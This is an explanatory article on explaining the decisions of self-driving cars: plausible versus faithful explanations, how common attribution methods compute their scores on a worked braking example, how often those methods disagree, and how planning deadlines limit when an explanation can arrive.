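# Explaining the decisions of self-driving cars: time limits and the faithfulness of post hoc explanations

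## What does it mean to explain a driving decision, and to explain it faithfully?

A self-driving car's software uses cameras and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake. Neural networks now do much of that work. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs resemble good driving. Nobody writes the rules by hand, and engineers cannot work out the reason for a particular manoeuvre by reading those numbers. Research on explainable driving tries to supply the reason in other ways, such as colouring the parts of a camera image that mattered most or producing a sentence of text. Such an explanation may come too late to be useful, and it may not match how the network made the decision.

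People who ask why a self-driving car did something need different answers at different times. Suppose the car brakes hard on an open road, with no vehicle ahead and nobody crossing. The passenger wants to know whether something is wrong. The safety driver, an employee who sits ready to take the wheel, has to decide immediately whether to take it. An engineer reviewing the recording the next morning wants to know which part of the software caused the braking and whether the same stretch of road will trigger it again. If a vehicle behind ran into the car, a crash investigator will ask what the system had detected and how it used that information.

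In their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) group the audiences for explanations into end users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. They also sort the questions people ask. Answering "Why did you brake?" means giving the factors behind what happened, answering "Why did you not change lanes?" means comparing what happened with something that did not, and answering "What would you do if the road were wet?" means making a prediction. Most of the methods they reviewed answered only plain "why" questions.

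A passenger can make do with a sentence in ordinary words, but an engineer needs far more detail for debugging, as Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) suggest that explanations mainly help users calibrate their trust, because people who understand why the car acts as it does can trust it about as far as its abilities justify. Investigators' need for explanations is clearest in what the International Telecommunication Union calls the Molly problem, which Omeiza and colleagues retell. An unoccupied car hits a girl named Molly who is crossing the road alone, and there are no eyewitnesses. Investigators must instead rely on a record of what the car observed and of the rules and signs behind its actions.

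### From sensors to control

The design of the driving system determines what an engineer can look up. In the older, modular design, perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects and road markings, and localisation software works out where the car is. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses the car's trajectory (its path and speeds), and control software converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. For the car on the open road, the engineer can check the log of what each component passed to the next. If perception reported a stationary object forty metres ahead and there was none, the planner worked correctly on false input, and the engineer next looks for the fault in the perception software.

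Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit modular systems with this traceability, but note that errors pass from one module to the next and accumulate. The traceability is also limited because perception is usually done by a neural network, so the log records a phantom object but not what in the image produced it.

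An end-to-end driving model replaces the handovers with one trained network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. Engineers build it this way so that every part is trained for the driving itself, but they no longer have a list of objects to inspect. Between input and output there are only activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next.

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) generates text as well as a trajectory. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined the released code of Alpamayo 1, a driving VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The model takes in the four latest frames from each of four cameras, the car's path over the past 1.6 seconds, and a written instruction to output reasoning and then a trajectory. A vision encoder converts the images into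 tokens, the units on which a language model works. A language decoder then generates a text about the scene, token by token. Finally, an action decoder produces an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, starting from random values and refining them in ten rounds. In every round it uses the stored internal state of the language decoder, which covers the images, the past motion and the text together. The trajectory can therefore depend on the text, but nothing in the design forces it to.

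Researchers call models like this high-dimensional because it takes a great many numbers to describe their inputs and internal states. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the design, uses an image of 448 by 280 pixels as its example. Sixteen frames of that size hold about 2 million pixels, or 6 million colour values. The vision encoder condenses each frame to 160 tokens, which makes 2,560 for all sixteen. If each token carries about 4,000 numbers, a usual width for a model of this size, through the 36 layers of the language decoder, a single decision involves several hundred million activations. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, total 10 billion in Alpamayo 1 and 34 billion in its successor, NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super. The output is 128 numbers, two for each tenth of a second. Any explanation short enough for a person to take in has to leave out nearly all of this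 computation, and may well leave out the part that made the car brake.

### Where an explanation comes from

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. The best-known form is the attribution map, a heat map over the camera image that scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. Some methods compute the scores by working backwards through the network, others by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes. For the braking car, the map might highlight a bridge's shadow on the road. Counterfactual explanations are also post hoc. They come from searching for a small, meaningful change to the image that would flip the output, such as removing the shadow. Developers like post hoc methods because they leave the driving model unchanged.

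A driving VLA writes an explanation as it produces a trajectory. NVIDIA describes the text from Alpamayo 2 Super as a trace that "explains the reasoning behind the decision". A line such as "slowing for a stopped vehicle ahead" is easy to understand. But the model learned to write such lines from descriptions of driving scenes written by people and other models, and a fluent line would look the same whether or not it matched the model's computation.

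Designers can also build the explanation into the decision. In a concept layer, each unit represents a named concept, such as "vehicle stopped ahead" or "approaching a junction", and the system must compute its decision from these units. When the car brakes, the engineer reads off which units were active. This looks like the safest arrangement, but it depends on the units representing the concepts they are labelled with.

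### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They were writing about language software, but their argument isn't specific to language. Suppose the text for the braking car reads "slowing for debris in the lane", and the recording shows a dark patch on the asphalt. The passenger finds this reasonable, but if the network in fact braked for the shadow of the bridge, the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. A heat map that highlights an empty piece of road may look like nonsense to everyone and still be faithful.

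People therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking explanation now signals a correct answer. Yet the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided. Similarly, a driving study in which explanations raise passengers' trust or help safety drivers take over sooner shows that the explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

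Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm of an unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the software reached it. A crash investigator who reads a car's written reasoning is in much the same position. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that calling a model interpretable by design is a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc method. Attention, a network's internal weighting of its inputs, was considered self-explanatory until experiments cast doubt on it.

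Finally, they concede that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for any method somebody will find inputs on which it goes wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, than collect counterexamples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this testable. It counts attribution scores as faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated set of changes to the input, and if training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. The second condition matters for camera images because a road scene with a black square in the middle resembles nothing in the training data, and the network's reaction to the square may have little to do with the original scene.

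### Changing one thing at a time

Those changes are interventions, which means setting an input, an internal activation or a piece of text to a chosen value and observing the effect downstream. For the braking car, the engineer removes only the shadow from the recorded images and runs the network again. If the planned braking disappears, the shadow was a cause of it. If the braking stays, either the shadow played no part or something else in the scene was enough to cause it.

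Agreement between an explanation and an action does not show that the explanation is faithful. Suppose a driving VLA's text mentions a braking vehicle ahead in 95 of 100 events where the self-driving car brakes. The model produces both the text and the trajectory from the same scene, and many features of a scene occur together. When the vehicle ahead brakes, its brake lights turn on, the gap shrinks, and the self-driving car's own speed, which the model also receives, has often begun to fall. The text might depend on the brake lights and the trajectory on the falling speed. The two would then agree just as often, even though the text had no influence on the trajectory and named the wrong cause.

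Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, built a test on this idea at Mercedes-Benz. They treat a model's explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis. Their software identifies the visual concepts the explanation cites, edits the image to change them, and checks whether the answer and the explanation change as they should. Across 120 general image questions, they found substantial gaps in several models. Driving research has been slower to adopt such tests. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that existing driving evaluations did not directly test whether the content of the text explains the trajectory. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish objects that influence the driving from objects that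 are merely visible. Plausible explanations can most easily go wrong here, for example by citing a parked van that is visible but has no effect on the driving.

Interventions can help people find faults in a model as well as grade explanations. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, reports an experiment with a classifier that predicted whether a car could turn right. It had a hidden flaw in that obstacles on either side of the road affected the prediction. None of the 20 participants who worked without explanations noticed the flaw, while 65% of the 20 who saw counterfactual images did. The groups are small, but the difference is large. Zablocki also rates counterfactual explanations as faithful and attribution maps as not faithful, which is the kind of yes-or-no rating Jacovi and Goldberg argue against. The edits can also change more than the feature being tested.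 In one of Zablocki's examples, the edit that put parked cars on both sides of the road also darkened the sky and brightened the dashboard, so those changes could have contributed to a changed prediction.

### The same output by another route

Even a clean edit leaves open whether an attribution is faithful to the model's internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) distinguishes this internal faithfulness from output faithfulness. An attribution has output faithfulness if changing the inputs it marks as important changes the output. It has internal faithfulness if those inputs affect the output through the same causal pathway, the chain of internal activations, that produced the original output.

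To test the map that marks the bridge's shadow, the engineer starts from a blank image and restores only the marked pixels. The braking comes back, so the map passes the output test. On the road, though, the shadow's edge may have set off units that normally respond to the rear of a stopped lorry. In the nearly blank test image, the dark patch might instead set off units that respond to tunnel entrances, which can also produce braking. Zhang and McMillan found such rerouting in image classifiers, where maps optimised for the output test kept most of their score after the researchers disabled the channels behind the original prediction.

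Whether this matters depends on who is asking. For the passenger, it is enough to know that the shadow made the car brake. The engineer also needs to know how the shadow led to braking, in order to predict what else will make the car brake and to check whether a repair has worked. Retraining the network on tunnel entrances will not stop it from detecting a phantom lorry under the next bridge.

### Late or wrong

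Time and faithfulness are separate limits, and meeting one does not help an explanation meet the other. A small text generator could attach a sentence to every manoeuvre within the planning cycle, the interval, often about 100 milliseconds, in which the planner must deliver a new trajectory. The sentence would arrive on time even if it had no connection with the planner. An engineer might instead spend a week rerunning the braking scene with one object removed at a time and find a well-tested cause. That explanation would be useful to the investigator but too late for the safety driver, because the whole takeover usually lasts a few seconds, according to a 2024 estimate by Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel.

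*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, argues that an explanation must be faithful for anyone to act on it safely, but that even a faithful one may be impossible to act on. In a car, part of the reason is that after the explanation is computed, a person still needs time to notice it, understand it and act. A correct heat map that appears at the instant of braking meets the planner's deadline, but the safety driver, who is watching the road, may never look at it.

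## How do attribution methods arrive at their scores?

Attribution scores always refer to a single number that the network produced, such as how hard the car plans to brake. The method assigns these scores to parts of the input, called features, which may be pixels, patches of an image or detected objects. The computation required is usually measured in passes. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass then works back from the output and computes its derivative with respect to every feature at once. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly.

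A very small network can show that these methods measure different things. Suppose it computes a braking score from two cues, x₁ for "brake lights ahead" and x₂ for "gap closing", and the score equals the stronger cue: f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). In the scene to explain, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.9, so the braking score is 1. With neither cue present, it is 0. Even though the function is fully known, the standard methods give the closing gap attribution scores ranging from 0 to 0.95.

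### Gradients

The oldest method, often called saliency, scores each feature by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, usually taking its absolute value. It needs one forward and one backward pass. At (1, 0.9) the brake lights are the stronger cue, so a slight change in them changes the braking score by the same amount, while a slight change in the gap has no effect, and the scores are (1, 0). A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which also gives (1, 0) here.

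In deep networks the gradient can differ wildly between two nearly identical images. SmoothGrad therefore averages it over N copies of the input with random noise added:

SGᵢ = average over noise ε of ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Averaging the gradient over N noisy copies of the input takes N forward and N backward passes. In some copies, the noise makes the gap cue larger than the brake-light cue, and the gap receives the whole gradient. The gap's score therefore depends on the noise level the user chooses. If the noise on each cue has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap is larger in 24% of copies, so the brake lights score 0.76 and the gap scores 0.24. With half as much noise, the scores are 0.92 and 0.08.

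A gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a network is already certain that a traffic light is red, the gradient for the light's redness may be zero because making the light slightly redder doesn't change the output.

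Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for absence, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral at K points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues put K between 20 and 300. The integral's scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At every step along the line, the change in f is the sum of the changes due to each feature, and the integral adds up each feature's changes over the whole line.

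The line from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, 0.9α). The brake-light cue has the higher value along this line, so its gradient is always 1 and the gap's is always 0. The scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for the brake lights and 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the gap, which add up to the full braking score. If both cues were 1, they would be tied along the whole line, and the maximum has no derivative where they tie. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses this line to (1, 1) to show that the method can be undefined for networks built from functions like the maximum. In practice, the result then depends on how the software breaks the tie.

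### Working back through the layers

Grad-CAM stops its backward pass at a late layer. The network holds a stack of feature maps there, coarse grids Aᵏ that each respond to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient and adds them up:

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂f/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so regions that lowered the braking score disappear from the picture. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In the braking example, suppose one feature map holds a 1 at the lead car's lights, another holds 0.9 on the road in front of that car, and the score is the larger of the two maps' totals. The first map then has weight 1 and the second has weight 0, so only the lights show up and the result is again (1, 0).

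Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also needs one forward and one backward pass, but it replaces derivatives with a bookkeeping rule. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit j then hands its relevance R down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed through the weights w:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The scores add up to the same total in every layer. For example, a network might compute the maximum of two positive cues, brake lights (x₁ = 1) and gap (x₂ = 0.9), as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 0.9 + 0.1. The unit with value 0.1 passes 1 to the brake lights and −0.9 to the gap. The other unit passes 0.9 to the gap, which cancels the −0.9, so the final scores are 1 for the brake lights and 0 for the gap.

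Practitioners often prefer versions of the rule that favour positive contributions. If the rule ignores negative ones, the scores become (0.1, 0.9). But a network could also compute the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and then the same rule gives (1, 0). The two networks behave identically on every scene but get nearly opposite explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect and require "implementation invariance", which Integrated Gradients satisfies because it depends only on the function the network computes. However, an engineer who wants to know which internal route led to the braking cannot find out from scores that are the same for both networks.

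Driving VLAs are built on transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together, so LRP needs extra rules for those layers. AttnLRP supplies such rules for standard attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, but could apply AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformer variants because the software has no rules for the forms of attention the others use.

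### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion covers one patch at a time, for example with a grey square, and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Removing the brake lights lowers the braking score from 1 to max(0, 0.9) = 0.9, while removing the closing gap leaves it at 1, so the attribution scores are (0.1, 0). They are small because each cue can stand in for the other. Reading them as shares of the credit would suggest that almost nothing made the car brake. But they exactly predict the effect of removing a single cue: if the brake lights were a false detection, correcting that alone would barely reduce the braking. An engineer relying on the gradient's scores of (1, 0) would expect the correction to fix the problem.

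Occlusion needs one forward pass for the original image and one for each patch. With patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the sixteen camera frames of Alpamayo 1 would require rerunning the model 2,560 times.

RISE covers many random parts of the image at once, typically in thousands of different masks, and needs a forward pass for each. A region's score is the average output over the masks that left it visible:

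φᵢ = (1/Np) Σₙ f(x under mask n) × zᵢₙ

Here zᵢₙ is 1 if mask n leaves region i visible and 0 if not, and p is the probability that a region stays visible. With two cues and p = ½, four masks are equally likely. The braking score is 0 with both cues covered, 1 with only the lights visible, 0.9 with only the gap visible and 1 with both visible. The lights therefore score (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the gap scores (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. These scores are averages, not shares of the braking score. A cue with no effect would still score 0.725, the mean over all four masks, so only the differences between regions are informative.

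LIME also starts from masked inputs but fits a simple linear model g to the results. It chooses the coefficients φ that minimise the weighted error

Σ π(z) × (f(x under mask z) − g(z))², where g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

The weights π(z) are larger for masks that change the scene less. Evaluating M masks requires M forward passes. If all four masks in the example have equal weight, the coefficients are (0.55, 0.45). If the weights are 1 for the full scene, 0.5 for each scene with one cue missing and 0.1 for the empty scene, the coefficients shrink to (0.28, 0.18). As the weight of the empty scene goes to zero, they approach (0.1, 0), the scores from occlusion. LIME's scores therefore depend on how much weight the user gives to scenes that differ more from the actual one.

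Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features join one after another, each earns the change in output when it joins, and the Shapley value is a feature's average earnings over all possible orders. With v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d features in all:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

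There are only two orders here. If the brake lights are added first, they contribute 1 and the gap then adds nothing. If the gap is added first, it contributes 0.9 and the lights add 0.1. The average is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for the lights and (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45 for the gap. These averages add up to 1, as the scores from Integrated Gradients do, but they take into account what the gap would have contributed alone.

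Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes 2ᵈ forward passes, which is over a million for 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods, most of which estimate these values with less computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that KernelSHAP, the best-known SHAP method for arbitrary models, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights, and that it returns the exact Shapley values if it uses every mask. In practice, it samples M masks.

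Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both add up gains on the way from the baseline to the input. The only difference is that Integrated Gradients raises all features together, while Shapley values raise them one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example in which the model outputs the smaller of two inputs instead of the larger. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to one input, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

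| Method | Brake lights | Gap closing | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad (noise 0.1) | 0.76 | 0.24 | N | N |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | K (20 to 300) | K |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, to the chosen layer |
| LRP (basic rule) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, modified |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 | patches + 1 | none |
| RISE | 1 | 0.95 | N (thousands) | none |
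| LIME (equal weights) | 0.55 | 0.45 | M | none |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2ᵈ exact, M sampled | none |

For ordinary image classifiers, Nishankar and colleagues measured averages from about 20 milliseconds per explanation for the cheapest methods to 11 seconds for occlusion.

### What the user has to choose

The baseline matters most for methods that compare the input with one in which features are absent. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel scores zero against a black image however much it influenced the network. If a car brakes for the dark shadow of a bridge, a black baseline would give the shadow scores near zero. Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average one. The baseline also changes which comparison the scores describe. If the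 engineer starts from a scene with the same closing gap but no brake lights, (0, 0.9), Integrated Gradients returns (0.1, 0), because the lights only raise the score from 0.9 to 1.

The straight line is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces it with a curved path and notes that any path preserves completeness, though a curved one may give two interchangeable features different scores.

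Shapley values don't specify what it means for a feature to be absent when features are correlated. The calculation above set the missing cue to zero. The alternative is to fill it in with what usually accompanies the visible cue. Suppose that 90% of scenes with such a closing gap also have brake lights at full strength, that the rest have none, and that the average braking score over all driving is close to zero. The expected score given only the gap is then 0.99, and the Shapley values become about (0.505, 0.495). Sarpong and Commey describe researchers' disagreement about which version to use. Setting features to zero may produce scenes unlike any in the network's training data, whereas filling them in credits the gap with braking that the lights caused.

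Grad-CAM requires the user to pick a layer. In most of the networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, the last grid had 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels, an area much larger than a distant brake light. In the standard vision transformer, the output is read from a separate token, so the last grid of image tokens receives no gradient. The researchers therefore had to use an earlier point in the last block.

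LIME and KernelSHAP usually work on superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour. If the patch that contains the brake lights also includes part of the rear window, the methods cannot score the two separately, however many samples they use.

With too few samples, the scores vary randomly between runs. When sampling is random, halving the typical error takes about four times as many passes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same prediction could rank different features highest, and that a larger pool of reference inputs did not consistently help. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that sorting numerical inputs into five or more bins changed LIME's scores no more than rerunning LIME did. If an engineer compares one LIME map from before a software update with one from after it, any difference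 may be only sampling noise.

### When the output is a trajectory

For a classifier, the obvious number to explain is the score of the class it predicted. A planner outputs a whole trajectory, which for Alpamayo 1 means 128 numbers, so an engineer must first reduce it to one. The engineer could pick a single value, such as the planned acceleration one second ahead. The sign of each score is then meaningful, because a region can push towards braking or against it, but the scores don't cover steering or anything that happens later.

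Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, use the distance between trajectories instead. They divide the images from six cameras into superpixels and pool them, so a patch of road behind the car is compared with one in front. A set of superpixels scores well if the planner produces nearly the original trajectory when given only that set, and if the trajectory changes a lot when the set is removed. A search adds the most valuable group of superpixels first, then the next, and then ranks the superpixels within each group. Each superpixel's score is the amount it raises the set's score when it is added. In the braking example, with both criteria weighted equally, the brake lights would score 1.1 and the gap 0.9, twice their Shapley values. The search runs the planner so many times that it took minutes per scene.

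Scoring a superpixel by how far its removal moves the trajectory ignores the direction of the change. A superpixel whose removal makes the car brake harder scores the same as one whose removal makes it speed up, if both trajectories move equally far from the original. Distance also does not work with plain gradients. It is at its minimum of zero at the original input, so the gradient of its square is zero there for every pixel. Because the action decoder in a model like Alpamayo 1 starts from random values, the engineer has to keep those values the same across all reruns, or some of the measured distance will come from chance.

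Integrated Gradients can score inputs for a trajectory once the trajectory is reduced to a single number. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to the planned trajectory of a driving VLA across seven camera views, to compare two versions of the model's image encoder. The attribution maps for the two versions highlight broadly the same objects, but one concentrates more on them and less on sky and buildings. In one scene, that version's map also marks a pedestrian or cyclist at the front left who is less apparent in the other. The paper says only that this "may indicate an additional visual cue", and two maps can't support a stronger claim.

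### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for the classic study of disagreement between methods, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. They compared the top features, their order and their signs, but ignored the raw scores, which they considered not comparable across methods. The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001, no better than chance. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary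 rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

Those experiments used small networks by today's standards, but recent measurements look similar. *HiLRP* (2026) compared several methods with sampled Shapley values on 50 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.52 and 0.45 on two transformers but 0.08 on a third, while that of Integrated Gradients was between 0.19 and 0.28 on all three. In credit scoring, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Which method is best also varies between networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by how well their maps located the object in the image, and the rankings for different networks correlated at only 0.35 on average.

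Much of the agreement and disagreement between attribution methods follows from their definitions. Methods that multiply by the feature's value agree with each other, and methods that do not multiply form a separate group. On one of their datasets, Krishna and colleagues found that gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, while plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad but not with either of those two. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports the same division in models of brain scans, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and as low as −0.35 between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method masks features and how it credits features that act together, both of which affect the scores for max(x₁,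 x₂).

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same baseline, path and way of removing features. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output over the same features, then comparing baselines, then measuring the sampling error, and only then reporting a conflict. This is sound advice for researchers, but it is less useful to an engineer who has two conflicting heat maps of a car that braked for no reason and must decide which question matters. If the aim is to stop the braking, the engineer needs to know what happens when a cue is removed, and occlusion tests this one cue at a time.

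Attribution methods can also agree without being faithful. In the braking example, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and basic LRP all give (1, 0), crediting only the brake lights. These results are not independent evidence, because all four methods follow the slope on the same side of the maximum. They therefore all miss that the closing gap would have braked the car almost as hard by itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree on them, but that agreement does not show that any of the explanations is faithful.

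## How much time does a driving decision leave for an explanation?

Whether an explanation will be ready in time depends on how many passes it needs, how long each pass takes on the car's computer, and how soon the planner must deliver its next trajectory. Published times for a single explanation range from a fraction of a planning cycle to nearly a minute, but researchers measured them with very different computers and models.

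### Where the deadline comes from

The parts of a self-driving car run at different rates. The cameras that feed Alpamayo 1 give the planner new images every 100 milliseconds. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested driving models on an electric van whose control software, or controller, issues a command every 10 milliseconds. Between plans, the controller follows the latest trajectory and corrects for the van's current position.

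*Alpamayo-R1* calls 100 milliseconds the typical real-time requirement for driving, but cites no standard or experiment for it. The number matches the time between frames from a camera that takes ten a second, and a planner that takes longer has to skip some frames. Huang and colleagues allowed 1.2 seconds because none of the camera-based models they considered could plan within a 10-millisecond control step, but their van drove at no more than 4 metres per second, about 14 km/h.

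At that speed, a car travels less than 5 metres in 1.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it travels 3 metres in 100 milliseconds and 36 metres in 1.2 seconds. The attribution method RISE took 6.34 seconds per image in one test, and in that time the faster car would travel 190 metres.

Even a short delay in braking can cause a collision at considerable speed. Suppose a car can slow by 7 metres per second every second, a reasonable figure for hard braking on dry asphalt. From 30 metres per second, it needs 30²/(2 × 7) = 64 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears at exactly that distance and the brakes come on 100 milliseconds late, the car travels 3 metres before it starts to slow, and it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 7 × 3) = 6.5 metres per second, or 23 km/h. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, it hits at 81 km/h. The impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, so the first tenth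 of a second adds more to it than any later tenth.

### When a plan comes late

Since a trajectory covers several seconds, a late plan is less dangerous if the controller can keep following the previous one. Huang and colleagues tested the effects of delay in a driving simulator, using SimLingo, a driving model that needs about 600 milliseconds per plan. They first set a deadline of 500 milliseconds and had the controller repeat its last command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of the routes. In another test, they froze the camera image in random bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds, while the model went on planning from the car's current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal, so old images did much less harm than repeated commands.

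They also delayed plans on purpose in the van, using LTF, a fast driving network that works from three cameras. With an extra 0.5 or 1.0 seconds, the van completed a 143-metre route on all six trips. With an extra 2.0 seconds, the typical plan in use was 3.88 seconds old, and the safety driver had to take over on both trips. At 4 metres per second, the van covers about 15 metres in 3.88 seconds. A car at motorway speed covers the same distance in half a second, so these few slow trips are weak evidence of how much delay is safe at that speed.

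An explanation has to meet the planning deadline only if the car needs it before acting. This is true of a driving VLA, which generates the text before the plan, and it would also be true if the car checked an attribution map before carrying out the plan. A map computed afterwards on separate hardware causes no delay, but most plans may then go unexplained. At ten plans a second, a method that takes 1.58 seconds can explain about one plan in 16, and a method that takes 33.5 seconds about one in 335.

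### Why the average is not enough

Suppose a planner usually takes 80 milliseconds but needs 400 in one cycle out of a hundred. If the car needs ten plans a second, each is due within 100 milliseconds, so the planner misses its deadline about once every ten seconds even though its average is 83 milliseconds. Each time, a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres before the new plan arrives. The slow cycles may also come at bad moments, because a model that writes text has more to describe at a busy junction than on an empty road.

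Huang and colleagues therefore compared the deadline with the 95th percentile, the time within which a model finishes 95% of its plans. ReCogDrive, one of the highest-scoring models they tested, had a median planning time of 1.15 seconds but a 95th percentile of 1.204 seconds, so it missed the deadline by 4 milliseconds. It then completed none of its five trips, although the researchers say such a small margin cannot be the reason.

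They also measured time from when the camera took the newest image, whereas most published times cover only the model's own computation. A model called DriveVA computed for 1.03 seconds per plan, but 1.50 seconds passed between the image and the finished plan. Most of the other 0.47 seconds was spent converting images and passing data between programs. LTF needed only 0.06 seconds of computation, but its plans took 0.77 seconds, counted from the oldest of the three camera images. For most of that time, the software was waiting for the last image to arrive. An explanation that starts from the same images is subject to all of these delays.

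### Attribution maps

Nishankar and colleagues measured roughly 20 milliseconds for the fastest attribution methods on image classifiers, which fits easily into a planning cycle. Methods that try many masks are far slower. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, Zhang and McMillan measured 1.58 seconds per map for their own method, 6.34 for RISE and 33.50 for Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask that best preserves the output. Their method adjusts masks of five sizes in 100 steps each, so every map takes 500 forward and 500 backward passes.

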